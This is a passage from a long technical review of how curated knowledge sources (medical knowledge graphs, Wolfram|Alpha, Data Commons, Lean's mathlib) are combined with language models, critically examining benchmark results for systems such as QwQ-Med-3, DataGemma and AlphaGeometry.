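QwQ-Med-3 beat the open models, including the original QwQ, by 10 to 20 percent. It also beat OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models of mid-2025, in all 15 categories. Its lead over those two was larger for less common conditions, such as congenital abnormalities, than for cancer and heart disease. One would expect this if the graph supplied facts that are scarce in ordinary text. Dedhia and colleagues describe the model as a step toward "medical superintelligence", but they compared it with other models, not with physicians.

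They also varied the training questions while keeping total computation constant. With 8,000 questions, three-link paths worked better than one-link paths, and an even mixture of lengths worked better still. Expanding the mixture to 24,000 questions helped further, though less than the longer paths had. ICD-Bench contains no one-link questions, so some of the benefit of longer paths may come from practice with questions more like those in the test.

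The improvement seemed largest on the hardest questions, but the researchers defined difficulty by how often the original QwQ got a question right in 16 attempts. Selecting questions that QwQ often got wrong makes almost any other model look better by comparison. The other models also scored lower on these questions, so the groups partly reflect real difficulty, but they exaggerate the gain over QwQ.

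Four existing medical tests are more informative, because their questions did not come from the graph. MedQA uses questions from medical licensing exams, PubMedQA has questions about research abstracts, MedMCQA uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and MMLU covers many subjects, including medicine. "Pooled" scores are based on the most common of several answers to each question.

| Model | MedQA | PubMedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU, medical part |
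|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, one answer | 85.62 | 71.00 | 69.26 | 90.46 |
| QwQ-Med-3, one answer | 82.72 | 76.00 | 71.03 | 90.64 |
| QwQ, pooled | 87.09 | 78.02 | 71.62 | 91.56 |
| QwQ-Med-3, pooled | 85.39 | 78.19 | 73.25 | 92.90 |

With pooled answers, the model gained less than 2 points on three tests and lost 1.7 on MedQA. These changes are far smaller than its lead on ICD-Bench, so most of that lead did not carry over to questions from other sources. Dedhia and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model reliably transfers what it learned.

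### Other explanations for the lead

The researchers removed training questions whose path exactly matched a test path or whose wording was very similar. They deliberately allowed partial overlap, so a training question might cover the link between mitotane and cholesterol while a test question combines it with the link to the cancer. This is a fair way to test whether a model can combine facts it has learned.

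A more serious problem is that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote both the training and test questions from the same graph. After training on 24,000 examples, QwQ-Med-3 had learned what kind of answer counts as correct in these questions, including in doubtful cases like the angled elbows. The other models had not been trained on such questions. Similarly, training on ConceptNet questions improved RoBERTa most on the test made from ConceptNet.

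The improvement may also come from Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. One training path is a single link, that aripiprazole may treat schizophrenia. The question made from it is which of four drugs would suit a patient who should avoid weight gain and movement problems. All four treat schizophrenia, so the link alone does not answer the question. Gemini answered it by comparing the drugs' side effects, and QwQ was trained on that comparison.

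The student model scored higher than its teacher, Gemini, on ICD-Bench, which copying alone would not easily explain. But Gemini was given the path when it wrote the reasoning, and not when it was tested. The path may have supplied medical facts that Gemini lacked, or it may only have indicated the intended answer.

The comparison with o3 and Gemini was also uneven, because those models got one attempt per question while QwQ-Med-3 could pool up to 16 attempts. On the four outside tests, pooling raised QwQ-Med-3's score by 2.2 to 2.7 points. A similar gain on ICD-Bench would explain a narrow lead but not a wide one.

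A follow-up from the same group partly tests whether the facts themselves helped. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, trained a smaller model on questions from the same graph and counted how many consecutive triples each test path shared with a training path. Accuracy was 82.0 percent with no shared triples and 78.4 percent with three. Only about 37 questions shared three triples, so the second figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, but accuracy also showed no upward trend as the number of shared triples increased.

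Kansal and Jha conclude that the model learned to combine facts instead of memorising paths. The result also makes it less likely that the gain came from the particular facts in the training questions, because questions that reused those facts should then have been easier, unless they were harder in other ways. Evidence from Dedhia and colleagues is compatible with this. They had a language model check QwQ's reasoning for each link in the path, and found that on shorter paths the original QwQ often mentioned the right links but still chose a wrong answer. For many questions, training may therefore have improved how the model used knowledge it already had, though the mitotane example looks more like a missing fact.

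### The missing control

Three comparisons would help separate these explanations:

| Training questions | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Gemini receives the same concepts without the links between them | How much the graph's links add to what Gemini already knows |
| Gemini receives only the disease category | How much the graph adds by making the questions more varied |
| Gemini receives paths with the links redirected at random | Whether the model needs true links or just practice with the format |

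The researchers would have to switch off the graders for both the real and the scrambled graph. Otherwise the graders would probably reject questions built on false paths, such as "mitotane treats asthma", and leave only those whose scrambled paths happened to be true. Each model should then take MedQA or another outside test as well as ICD-Bench.

Neither of the Princeton group's papers reports any of these comparisons, though researchers do run them on other biomedical systems. *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a graph network that predicts how drugs change gene activity. Shuffling the graph's links lowered the network's score from 0.708 to 0.537, below that of simpler networks. That system's task and design are very different from QwQ-Med-3's, but the result shows that such a test can give a clear result when the links matter.

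### Graph paths as a reward

Kansal and Jha also used the graph to reward the model. After fine-tuning, the model writes two responses to each practice question, and training makes the higher-scoring one more likely. The score has two parts:

R = R_answer + R_path

R_answer is 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. R_path depends on coverage, the share of the words in the path's concepts that appear in the model's reasoning:

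R_path = min(1.2 × coverage + b, 1.5)

The bonus b is 0.3 if at least two of the words appear and 0 otherwise. Repetitive text lowers R_path.

For example, the concepts in the mitotane path contain five words: adrenal, cortical, carcinoma, mitotane and hypercholesterolemia. All except "mitotane" already appear in the question.

| Response | Coverage | R_path | R_answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
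| Says mitotane raises cholesterol, right answer | 5/5 | 1.50 | 0.1 | 1.60 |
| Repeats the question's terms, never names the drug, right answer | 4/5 | 1.26 | 0.1 | 1.36 |
| Says mitotane lowers cholesterol, wrong answer | 5/5 | 1.50 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Repeats the question's terms, wrong answer | 4/5 | 1.26 | −1 | 0.26 |

Repeating words from the question gets a reward of 1.26, and working out the hidden drug adds only 0.24. The path reward also leaves out the relations between concepts, so a false statement about mitotane gets the same reward as a true one. *Lung-R1* (2026), a model for lung disease, has a stricter reward. Half of it is for the diagnosis, a quarter for claims that the graph supports, and a quarter for getting the relations right, including their direction.

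Kansal and Jha report a large improvement even with the simple reward. Qwen3 14B, an open model less than half the size of QwQ-32B, scored 75.95 percent on ICD-Bench after fine-tuning on all 24,660 of their questions. When they used 5,000 of those questions for reward training instead, it scored 83.62 percent. The gain was 11.1 points on five-link paths, although the training paths had at most three links. The model also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the longest paths.

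Kansal and Jha tried different rewards on the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3, which gives a better idea of what the path contributed:

| Reward used after fine-tuning | Accuracy on ICD-Bench |
|---|---|
| None | 70.86 |
| Path only | 79.29 |
| 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one | 79.46 |
| The same, plus path | 68.03 |
| 0.1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one | 79.54 |
| The same, plus path | 82.20 |

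Rewarding only the answer, with a penalty for mistakes, produced about three-quarters of the total gain. Adding a reward for the path raised the score by another 2.7 points, but combining the path reward with the ordinary answer reward lowered it by 11.4. The researchers also tried reward training without fine-tuning the model first, and adding the path reward to the answer reward lowered the score by 2 to 3 points at each of three data sizes. The path reward therefore helped in only one of five comparisons, and the researchers do not report repeated runs that would show how much the scores vary by chance.

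The path reward works surprisingly well by itself, but it is not independent of the answer, because the last concept in the path usually is the answer or points to it. A useful control would reward the model for mentioning words from another question's path. The researchers do not report a run that rewarded the larger model only for the answer, so it is unclear how much of its 7.7-point gain came from the path reward.

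The results on long paths are also weaker evidence of multi-step reasoning than they seem. The 14B model's best score, 89 percent, was on five-link questions, which suggests that each extra link did not make a question harder. One five-link path starts at Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, and passes through brain tumours, the drug hydroxycarbamide and pregnancy before it reaches oxandrolone, an anabolic steroid. The question describes a 17-year-old girl with the cancer who needs help to regain muscle, and asks what her doctor should consider most. The answer is that some anabolic steroids can harm a fetus. A model can get this right without thinking of brain tumours or hydroxycarbamide. Dedhia and colleagues left paths of more than three links out of the training data because they had observed that such paths often pass through weak or meaningless connections.

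### Independent tests

Zeng and colleagues at the University of Bologna reviewed 25 studies that combined UMLS with language models. Of these, 84 percent did not specify which edition they used, and among the studies that described how they selected from UMLS, no two did it the same way. Two studies that both report a gain from UMLS may therefore have used very different knowledge.

They also retrained two older systems, QA-GNN and GreaseLM, on MedQA. QA-GNN scored 38.5 percent with a graph from the Diseases Database and DrugBank, the sources behind QwQ-Med-3's graph, and 37.4 percent with an almost empty graph. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. GreaseLM scored 38.8 percent with the first graph and 36.7 percent with the almost empty one, so the graph probably helped it a little.

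These sources could hardly help, because the program that matched MedQA's text to concepts found an average of only one per question. In the files released with the original QA-GNN, 59 percent of the answer options had no matching concept. When the system found none, it inserted a placeholder, the amino acid serine for a question or ethanol for an answer. With a full UMLS edition from 2023, the program found about 68 concepts per question, but QA-GNN's score stayed between 37.5 and 38.7 percent across all the versions tested. Both systems use a small language model and score only moderately above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so a current model might make better use of the same facts.

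Zeng and colleagues therefore put UMLS facts into the prompts of ten newer models. With the facts, each model correctly answered some of the questions it had previously got wrong. This can't show an overall gain, because the score on questions a model got wrong can only rise, and even a meaningless change to the prompt might correct some of the answers. The researchers acknowledge that their measure doesn't show which kind of fact most improves overall accuracy.

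Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) did measure overall accuracy in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*. They had a language model write queries to PrimeKG, another public graph of drugs and diseases, and gave the results to four OpenAI models of increasing strength. They then repeated the experiment with a graph of invented drugs and diseases. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

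| Model | MedQA, alone | MedQA, with PrimeKG | Invented facts, alone | Invented facts, with their graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100 |

PrimeKG made no clear difference to any model's score on MedQA, although 82 percent of the queries returned results. The same method was almost perfect on facts the models could not have known. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company that develops the graph database they used, so they had no obvious reason to want the negative result. However, their conclusion that hospitals should apply such graphs to private data suits the company, and they tested it only with invented facts and very direct questions.

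The experiment tested lookup, so it does not rule out a benefit from training on graph paths. But it suggests that even fairly weak models already know most of the public medical facts a licensing exam requires. If so, a graph of common diseases and established drugs would add little new information, whether the model looks it up or trains on it.

Models can also answer some questions about new facts without the graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested models on 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models had been trained. Without the graph, the models matched about 84 percent of the drugs to the right condition, often because part of a drug's name reveals its type. For example, "-penem" marks a group of antibiotics. The clearest exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, whose name gives no hint of its use. The models matched it to the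 right condition in only 1 of 12 attempts on their own, but answered correctly when they could look it up.

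## Wolfram|Alpha and Data Commons: asking a curated source for the answer

A graph of drugs and diseases can return only the facts that somebody put into it. Wolfram|Alpha, a question-answering system that Stephen Wolfram's company released in 2009, can calculate answers that nobody has written down, such as the distance between two small towns. Data Commons, Google's free collection of public statistics, can supply figures that change with every census. A language model queries either one through a tool call.

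### A tool call from start to finish

A language model only produces text, so it cannot query a database by itself. Developers train it, or instruct it in its prompt, to write a request in a set format when a question needs a calculation or an outside fact. The software around the model detects the request, pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues writing.

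The distance below is an example from *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT* (Wolfram, 2023). The statistic is a simplified example from *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

| Step | A calculation | An official statistic |
|---|---|---|
| The user's question | How far is it from Chicago to Tokyo? | Has the use of renewables increased in the world? |
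| What the model lacks | A distance it may never have read | Published figures for two years |
| The request | Distance from Chicago to Tokyo | Renewable share of world energy consumption in 2000 and in 2021 |
| What the source does | Finds both cities' coordinates and applies a formula | Matches the words to a statistic, a place and a year, then looks up the figures |
| The result | About 6,300 miles | 16.87 and 18.71 percent, from a United Nations database |
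| The model's answer | Tokyo is about 6,300 miles from Chicago | Yes, the share rose from about 17 to about 19 percent |

For the distance, a simple formula treats the Earth as a sphere of radius R:

d = R · arccos( sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ )

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the cities' latitudes, 41.88° and 35.68° north, and Δλ is the difference in longitude, 132.68°. The arccos is 1.591 radians, and multiplying it by the Earth's radius of 3,959 miles gives 6,300 miles. A reader pointed out in a comment under Wolfram's article that it contained two distances, 6,313 and 6,296 miles. Even a calculated distance depends on which point people choose in each city and what shape they assume for the Earth, and either choice could explain the gap.

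### What people built

Wolfram's staff spent decades selecting and checking data, writing the methods that use it, and developing Wolfram Language, the programming language that combines the two. The hand-built part of Wolfram|Alpha includes procedures as well as facts. In his obituary of Lenat, Wolfram contrasted this with Cyc's reliance on logic. A logical statement can record that Mars is a planet in the Solar System, while Wolfram|Alpha has an algorithm for computing its detailed motion.

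Data Commons holds more than 250 billion figures from census bureaus, health ministries, the United Nations and similar bodies, far too many for anyone at Google to check individually. Google's team joined the datasets by tracking down the assumptions behind each one and describing all the datasets in one shared vocabulary. A program can therefore compare unemployment in two countries without first working out how each agency labels its columns. R. V. Guha, who had helped lead Cyc, co-wrote *Knowing When to Ask*.

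### Wolfram's case for the pairing

In January 2023 Wolfram argued that ChatGPT and Wolfram|Alpha could make up for each other's weaknesses. ChatGPT wrote text that resembled human writing, which is good enough for an essay. But it got the distance to Tokyo wrong, and it invented livestock figures for Turkey while naming a relevant source. A model does not learn this distance by reading about many others, because finding it takes an algorithm. Wolfram did not expect larger networks to remove the problem, citing what he calls computational irreducibility, the idea that some processes can only be worked out step by step.

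The two systems were easy to connect because both accept English. Wolfram|Alpha translates the question into Wolfram Language, so the language model doesn't have to do the kind of formal translation that GPT-3 got wrong in CycL.

Wolfram had once hoped that Cyc would turn stories into equations for Wolfram|Alpha to solve, as language models now do. Wolfram|Alpha could solve equations, but it could not handle a story about a girl who loses three of her seven marbles down a drain, because recognizing this as subtraction takes common sense. He suggested using Cyc for this step, but despite many reminders, he and Lenat never tried it.

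In March 2023, a plugin, an add-on that ChatGPT could call, connected it to Wolfram|Alpha. Wolfram (2023) explains in *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* that ChatGPT could send either a question in English or a program in Wolfram Language. If a program produced errors, ChatGPT could rewrite it and try again. Users could open a box to see what ChatGPT had sent and what came back, a record that doesn't exist for answers from a model's weights. Wolfram advised users always to open it.

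### Davis and Aaronson's 105 problems

*Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) examined how well the connection worked. Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at New York University, and Scott Aaronson, of the University of Texas, was then on leave at OpenAI. They wrote 105 new problems in science and mathematics. GPT-4 attempted each one with the Wolfram plugin and again with Code Interpreter, which let it write and run Python programs.

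The problems came in three sets. One had 32 rather tedious calculations, such as the angle between Sirius and the Sun as seen from Vega. Another had 53 questions that needed no calculation, such as whether Caracas, Amarillo and Quebec are in clockwise order. The last had 20 calculations whose answers somebody might be curious about, several of them about black holes.

In 2024 Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave the same problems to a newer OpenAI model without Wolfram|Alpha.

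| Problems | Random guessing | GPT-4 with Wolfram | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tedious calculations | – | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| 53 without calculation | 22.6 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| 20 curious calculations | – | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

Davis and Aaronson traced many failures to the link between GPT-4 and the plugins. GPT-4 called Wolfram|Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War, got no useful result and stopped, although it could give the date without a plugin. In another problem, Wolfram|Alpha returned an exact fraction with more than 1,500 digits in the numerator and denominator. GPT-4 could not estimate its size and did not request a decimal. Once it sent Wolfram|Alpha the formula for force, mass times acceleration, and got the same formula back. It also skipped calls that would have helped, and made a mistake in a compound-interest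 problem that a short program would have solved.

GPT-4 with Wolfram|Alpha failed completely on 23 of the 32 tedious calculations. Davis and Aaronson attributed 16 of those failures to errors in interpreting the problem or setting up the analysis. A better link between the two systems would not have fixed these errors, because Wolfram|Alpha would still have received the wrong calculation.

They were confident that both plugins helped, but they ran too few tests of GPT-4 alone to measure how much. They also mention SciBench, a larger study from the same summer, in which models scored lower when prompted to write Wolfram code. That study used its own prompts rather than the plugin.

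By 2024 o1-preview, a stronger model without Wolfram|Alpha, had overtaken both combinations. The problems had been online for a year, though Davis doubted that this explained much of the improvement. He also ran only 3 of the 12 clockwise questions and counted the rest as correct, because o1-preview had found a method that should work for all of them. A curated source could still help with one of the model's remaining errors. When asked how many total lunar eclipses occurred between Jules Verne's death and the first moon landing, o1-preview listed dates that it attributed to NASA but that bore no relation to NASA's actual list.

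### What Wolfram offers in 2026

OpenAI stopped supporting plugins in April 2024, so the system that Davis and Aaronson tested no longer exists. Wolfram announced replacements that work with many language models in February 2026, in *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*. One uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside tools. Another combines a language model with Wolfram's technology in a single service, and a third lets developers build individual parts of that technology into their own systems.

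Wolfram's company offers a free online MCP service that answers each request separately. A version for people who own its software can also work with their files and carry results from one step to the next. The company promises computed results free of hallucinations but gives no test scores. The promise can only apply to the calculation, because the language model still writes the request and phrases the answer.

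### DataGemma: checking figures or fetching tables

In 2024, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Google measured what Data Commons added to Gemma, Google's family of open language models. They tried two methods and called the resulting models DataGemma.

The first method checks each figure as the model writes it:

1. The model writes a figure, and next to it a question in plain English that should lead to the official one.
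2. A program picks out the statistic, the place and any comparison in the question. It finds the statistic by closeness in meaning and the place by name.
3. It fits these into one of a small number of query templates and looks up the answer.
4. The user sees the model's figure and the official one together, with the source.

Gemma learned to do this from about 400 examples. A stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, added the questions to Gemma's answers, and people corrected them. The researchers used questions in English because Data Commons has millions of variables, and teaching a model all their codes would be impractical. The method resembles Lenat and Marcus's proposal that Cyc check a model's output, except that Data Commons looks up a number without reasoning about it.

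The second method fetches data before the model answers. A fine-tuned Gemma turns the user's question into several simple ones, such as "What is the life expectancy in each country?" Data Commons returns tables, and Gemini 1.5 Pro receives them along with the original question. The combined input averaged 38,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and once reached 348,000.

The team wrote 101 test questions, 96 of them involving public statistics. These are the results for checking each figure:

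| Model | Figures with an official one to compare | Model's own figure right | Data Commons figure right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 7 billion weights | 366 | 4.9% | 57.7% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | 114 | 16.7% | 58.8% |

The improvement is large, but about four in ten of the Data Commons figures were still wrong for the sentence. Usually, either the right statistic was missing and the program returned a related one, or Gemma's question left out something important. Such a mistake may be harder to notice than an invented number because it comes with an official source. In 7 percent of the larger model's comparisons, Gemma's figure was correct and the Data Commons figure was wrong, so replacing every figure automatically would have introduced some errors.

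Data Commons often returned no figure to compare. Radhakrishnan and colleagues write that only 23 to 24 percent of Gemma's questions got a reply, although their counts imply 46 percent for the smaller model (366 of 793) and 28 percent for the larger one (114 of 407). The most common reason for a missing reply was that Data Commons did not have the data. Its coverage is best for the United States and much thinner for poorer countries.

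Low coverage limits the overall gain. If the source replies to a share c of the requests with accuracy s, and the model's own figures have accuracy m, the final accuracy is:

c · s + (1 − c) · m

For the larger model, this gives 0.28 × 58.8 + 0.72 × 16.7, or about 28 percent, assuming Gemma's figures were equally accurate whether or not Data Commons returned an answer. That is about 12 points better than Gemma alone, compared with 42 points better where Data Commons did return one.

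Fetching tables first produced more accurate figures:

| | Gemini alone | With tables, smaller Gemma asking | With tables, larger Gemma asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions answered with statistics | 9% | 24% | 29% |
| Figures given | 28 | 210 | 190 |
| Figures that were accurate | 39% | 98.6% | 98.9% |

The 99 percent measures how often Gemini copied numbers correctly from the tables, not how often its answers were right. Only 72 to 76 percent of the conclusions it drew from those numbers were accurate. For example, it left a country out of a top five and treated a median age of 35 as evidence of many young professionals. Data Commons returned no figures for about seven in ten test questions, mostly because the data was missing or Gemma had generated the wrong questions.

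These results come from a small test that the developers ran largely themselves, and from models that are now old. A current model would probably write better queries, but it could not retrieve data that Data Commons lacks.

### Opening Data Commons to agents

Google made Data Commons available to AI agents through an MCP server in September 2025. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) describes requests that take several lookups, such as comparing life expectancy, inequality and economic growth across the BRICS countries. The ONE Campaign, which works on health and economic opportunity in Africa, used the server to build a tool that finds the countries most dependent on foreign money for health care. According to Data Commons (2025), an organisation can also run the server on its own data, which could fill some of the gaps in coverage.

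At first, developers had to install the server on their own machines. This did not suit high-security workplaces or services with many users, so Google began hosting it in February 2026 (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*). Shah presents the server as a way to reduce hallucinations but gives no accuracy figures, and no evaluation of it appears to have been published since.

### Can code and web search replace a curated source?

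A model that can write programs may not need Wolfram|Alpha to calculate for it. Wolfram's point about processes without shortcuts is a reason to hand the steps to a program, but that program could just as well be written in Python. *MATHSENSEI* (Das, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) compared the options by giving GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, different tools for 5,000 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The table shows the percentage GPT-3.5 solved.

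| Tools | All problems | Intermediate algebra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 16.2 |
| Bing web search | 38.7 | 16.3 |
| Wolfram | 42.6 | 31.5 |
| Python | 44.6 | 21.1 |
| Python, then Wolfram | 47.6 | 35.0 |

Python did slightly better than Wolfram|Alpha overall, as Code Interpreter had in Davis and Aaronson's test. Adding Wolfram|Alpha to Python still raised the score by 3 points, and Wolfram|Alpha did much better than Python on intermediate algebra, where GPT-3.5's programs often crashed. It also helped with a problem about the number of ways to arrange the letters of "NINE". GPT-3.5's program calculated 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, which doesn't account for the repeated N. With Wolfram|Alpha, GPT-3.5 queried the permutations of the word and got the correct answer, 12. Python can list the permutations too, so a model that writes better programs would need less help. On easy school problems, every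 added tool lowered the score, from 77.0 percent to between 56.0 and 74.1 percent.

The Python programs also depended on hand-built knowledge, because they used SymPy, a free library in which volunteers have written out rules for algebra and calculus. The choice for calculation is therefore often between two hand-built sources, and the open one is easier to build on. Chaudhri and colleagues complain about restricted access to both Wolfram|Alpha and Cyc.

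MATH tests calculation, so it reveals little about the value of curated data. In *StatGPT*, a study of official statistics at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for the G7 countries' growth rates from 2018 to 2025, as given in the IMF's latest *World Economic Outlook*. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was right 34 percent of the time when they repeated the request in one conversation and 17 percent when they used separate conversations. Even with the publication loaded, it was right only 14 percent of the time, though they tried this just five times.

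Their alternative, StatGPT, has the language model write a query to the official agency's database, much like the Wikidata queries described earlier. Tebrake and colleagues write that users then get the exact published figure every time, but a query for the wrong series will return the wrong figure.

Web search has a similar weakness when the answer takes more than one lookup. *DRAMA* (2025) describes a search agent that could open a page listing the minimum wage in each US state but could not say how many states were above the federal minimum. The paper's own agent deals with this problem without a central database by downloading data in different formats and analysing it, but it still needs somebody to have published a reliable table. A model that can search and write code may therefore be able to do without Data Commons, but it would still need the statistical agencies that supply the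 data.

Nobody seems to have compared Data Commons with a current search agent on the same questions. Such a test should include figures that an agency has since revised, because old versions remain on the web. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each and never mentioned a retraction. The OECD warns that discontinued statistics may keep circulating in the same way. Data Commons can avoid outdated figures only if its own copy is current, whereas StatGPT queries the agency's database and gets the revised figure as soon as the agency publishes it.

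## Formal mathematics: mathlib and rule-generated geometry proofs

A correctly proved theorem stays true, whereas agencies revise their statistics. A program can also check the proof. Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for such a program to read. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft Research in 2013. Hundreds of people, most of them volunteers, have built its main library, mathlib, since 2017. Mathlib had 8,312 files in September 2026, according to the Lean developer Ullrich (2026).

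### A theorem and its proof

This short theorem about whole numbers uses mathlib's definition of "even":

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  use m + n
  rw [hm, hn]
  ring
```

The first line states the theorem: if a and b are even, so is a + b. The other lines prove it:

1. Mathlib defines an even number as some number added to itself. Since a is even, there is an m with a = m + m. The label hm refers to this fact.
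2. In the same way, b = n + n.
3. The proof proposes m + n as the number that gives a + b when added to itself.
4. Replacing a and b leaves (m + m) + (n + n) = (m + n) + (m + n) to prove.
5. The command "ring" proves this by the ordinary rules of algebra.

If someone wrote "use m + m" by mistake, Lean would reject the proof at the last line.

Mathlib fits the definition of a hand-built knowledge base because people wrote most of its statements in a logical language, and programs can search and reason with them. Chaudhri and colleagues name Lean among the languages that could express their proposed knowledge resource. Like Cyc's rule that people love their children, the theorem about even numbers uses variables to cover every case.

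But nothing in mathlib is default-true. "Prime numbers are odd" would work well as a rule of thumb in Cyc, since 2 is the only exception. In Lean, people can prove it only if they add the condition that the prime is not 2. Each theorem includes its own conditions, so mathlib doesn't need contexts like Cyc's microtheories.

Cyc has to find its own arguments, which is why its general theorem prover kept running out of time. Lean's core program, the kernel, only has to check a proof it is given, which is usually much easier.

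Replacing every name with a random symbol, as in Yudkowsky's test, does little harm here. If "Even" became "G7", a G7 would still be defined as a number added to itself, and the proof would still pass. The definition alone determines whether 6 is even, so it needs no link to the outside world, unlike Cyc's rule about eating.

Lean's guarantee has limits. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that let a very short bogus proof pass. Using a second, independently written checker makes it less likely that a bogus proof will be accepted. No checker can verify that a formal statement means what its author intended, so people still have to read the statements and definitions.

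### AlphaGeometry: proofs generated from rules

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2024, did not use Lean or mathlib. It had its own small language for points, lines and circles, and a few dozen deduction rules that people had written. One such rule, in simplified form, is:

XY = UV ∧ YZ = VW ∧ ZX = WU → ∠XYZ = ∠UVW

If two triangles have equal sides, the matching angles are equal.

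Many geometry problems need a point or line that isn't in the original figure. Suppose a triangle has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The rule above needs two triangles to compare, and adding D, the midpoint of BC, provides them. The three sides of triangle ABD equal those of triangle ACD, so the angles at B and C are equal.

The rules can finish the proof once D is there, but they cannot choose D, because there are endless points to try. AlphaGeometry used a language model for this choice, and the rules themselves generated its training data:

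1. A program built random figures from simple constructions, such as taking a midpoint.
2. It ran the rules forward from each figure until they produced nothing new. A second component worked out the algebra of angles, lengths and ratios.
3. For each conclusion, it traced back which starting facts and steps the proof needed.
4. It looked for points that the proof needed but the statement did not. In the example, the statement needs only A, B and C, so D becomes something the model has to learn to propose.

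This process started from nearly a billion random figures and produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, none of them written by a person. The longest proof had 247 steps, and about 9 million proofs included an added point or line. The researchers trained a model with about 150 million weights on all the proofs and then fine-tuned it on those 9 million.

Given a new problem, AlphaGeometry applies the rules first. If they don't prove the goal, the model proposes a construction and AlphaGeometry applies the rules again, repeating these steps until it proves the goal or runs out of time. The researchers tested it on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students.

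| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Deduction rules only | 7 |
| Rules and algebra | 14 |
| The same, with GPT-4 proposing constructions | 15 |
| The same, with hand-written advice on constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |

With the model, the system solved 11 more problems than the rules and algebra could solve alone. GPT-4, a far larger model trained on ordinary text, added only one in the same role, so the gain depended on which language model was used.

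However, the hand-built methods were stronger than the table suggests. Later in 2024, Sinha and colleagues combined the rules with Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, and solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop without a learned model. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry brought its total to 27.

AlphaGeometry2 followed in February 2025. It solved 42 of the 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 27 for the original and an average of 40.9 for gold medallists. Without the language model, its improved rules solved only 16. Google DeepMind changed almost every part of the system, including the rules, the amount of generated data, the search and the model, so the score of 42 does not show how much each change contributed.

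### Why this worked for geometry

AlphaGeometry used roughly the method that Lenat and Marcus had proposed for Cyc, running the rules forward and training a model on the results. Even a 247-step geometry proof is reliable, because errors cannot build up along it as they can along a chain of Cyc's rules, which are true only by default.

Useful conclusions were also easy to select in geometry, whereas somebody would have to decide which of Cyc's conclusions were useful. AlphaGeometry's program tracked which points each proof needed, so it could pick out examples for training the language model in the one skill the rules lacked, adding new points to a diagram.

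The finished AlphaGeometry system also kept the rules, so a bad suggestion from the model could waste time but could not produce a false proof. In the training-text proposal for Cyc, the model would learn from the derived sentences and then answer alone, with nothing to stop it from repeating a mistake. A closer copy of AlphaGeometry would have the model suggest a missing assumption, such as that rain will reach an open terrace, and leave Cyc to complete the argument. But Cyc would also need a way to decide whether the assumption was true, which is unnecessary when the model suggests adding a midpoint to a geometry diagram, because a midpoint always exists.

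### AlphaProof: three uses of one library

Geometry needs only a small set of rules. For algebra and number theory, Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, which works in Lean and uses mathlib. It competed on the 2024 IMO problems, and Hubert and colleagues described it in *Nature* in November 2025. Its training had several stages:

1. A network with 3 billion weights learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
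2. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 300,000 proof steps from mathlib. Each example paired what remained to be proved with the step a person took next.
3. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It wrote many versions of each, about 80 million statements in all.
4. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement. Lean checked the steps, and the network trained on what had worked.
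5. For the hardest test problems, the system generated many variations of the problem and practised on those before returning to the original.

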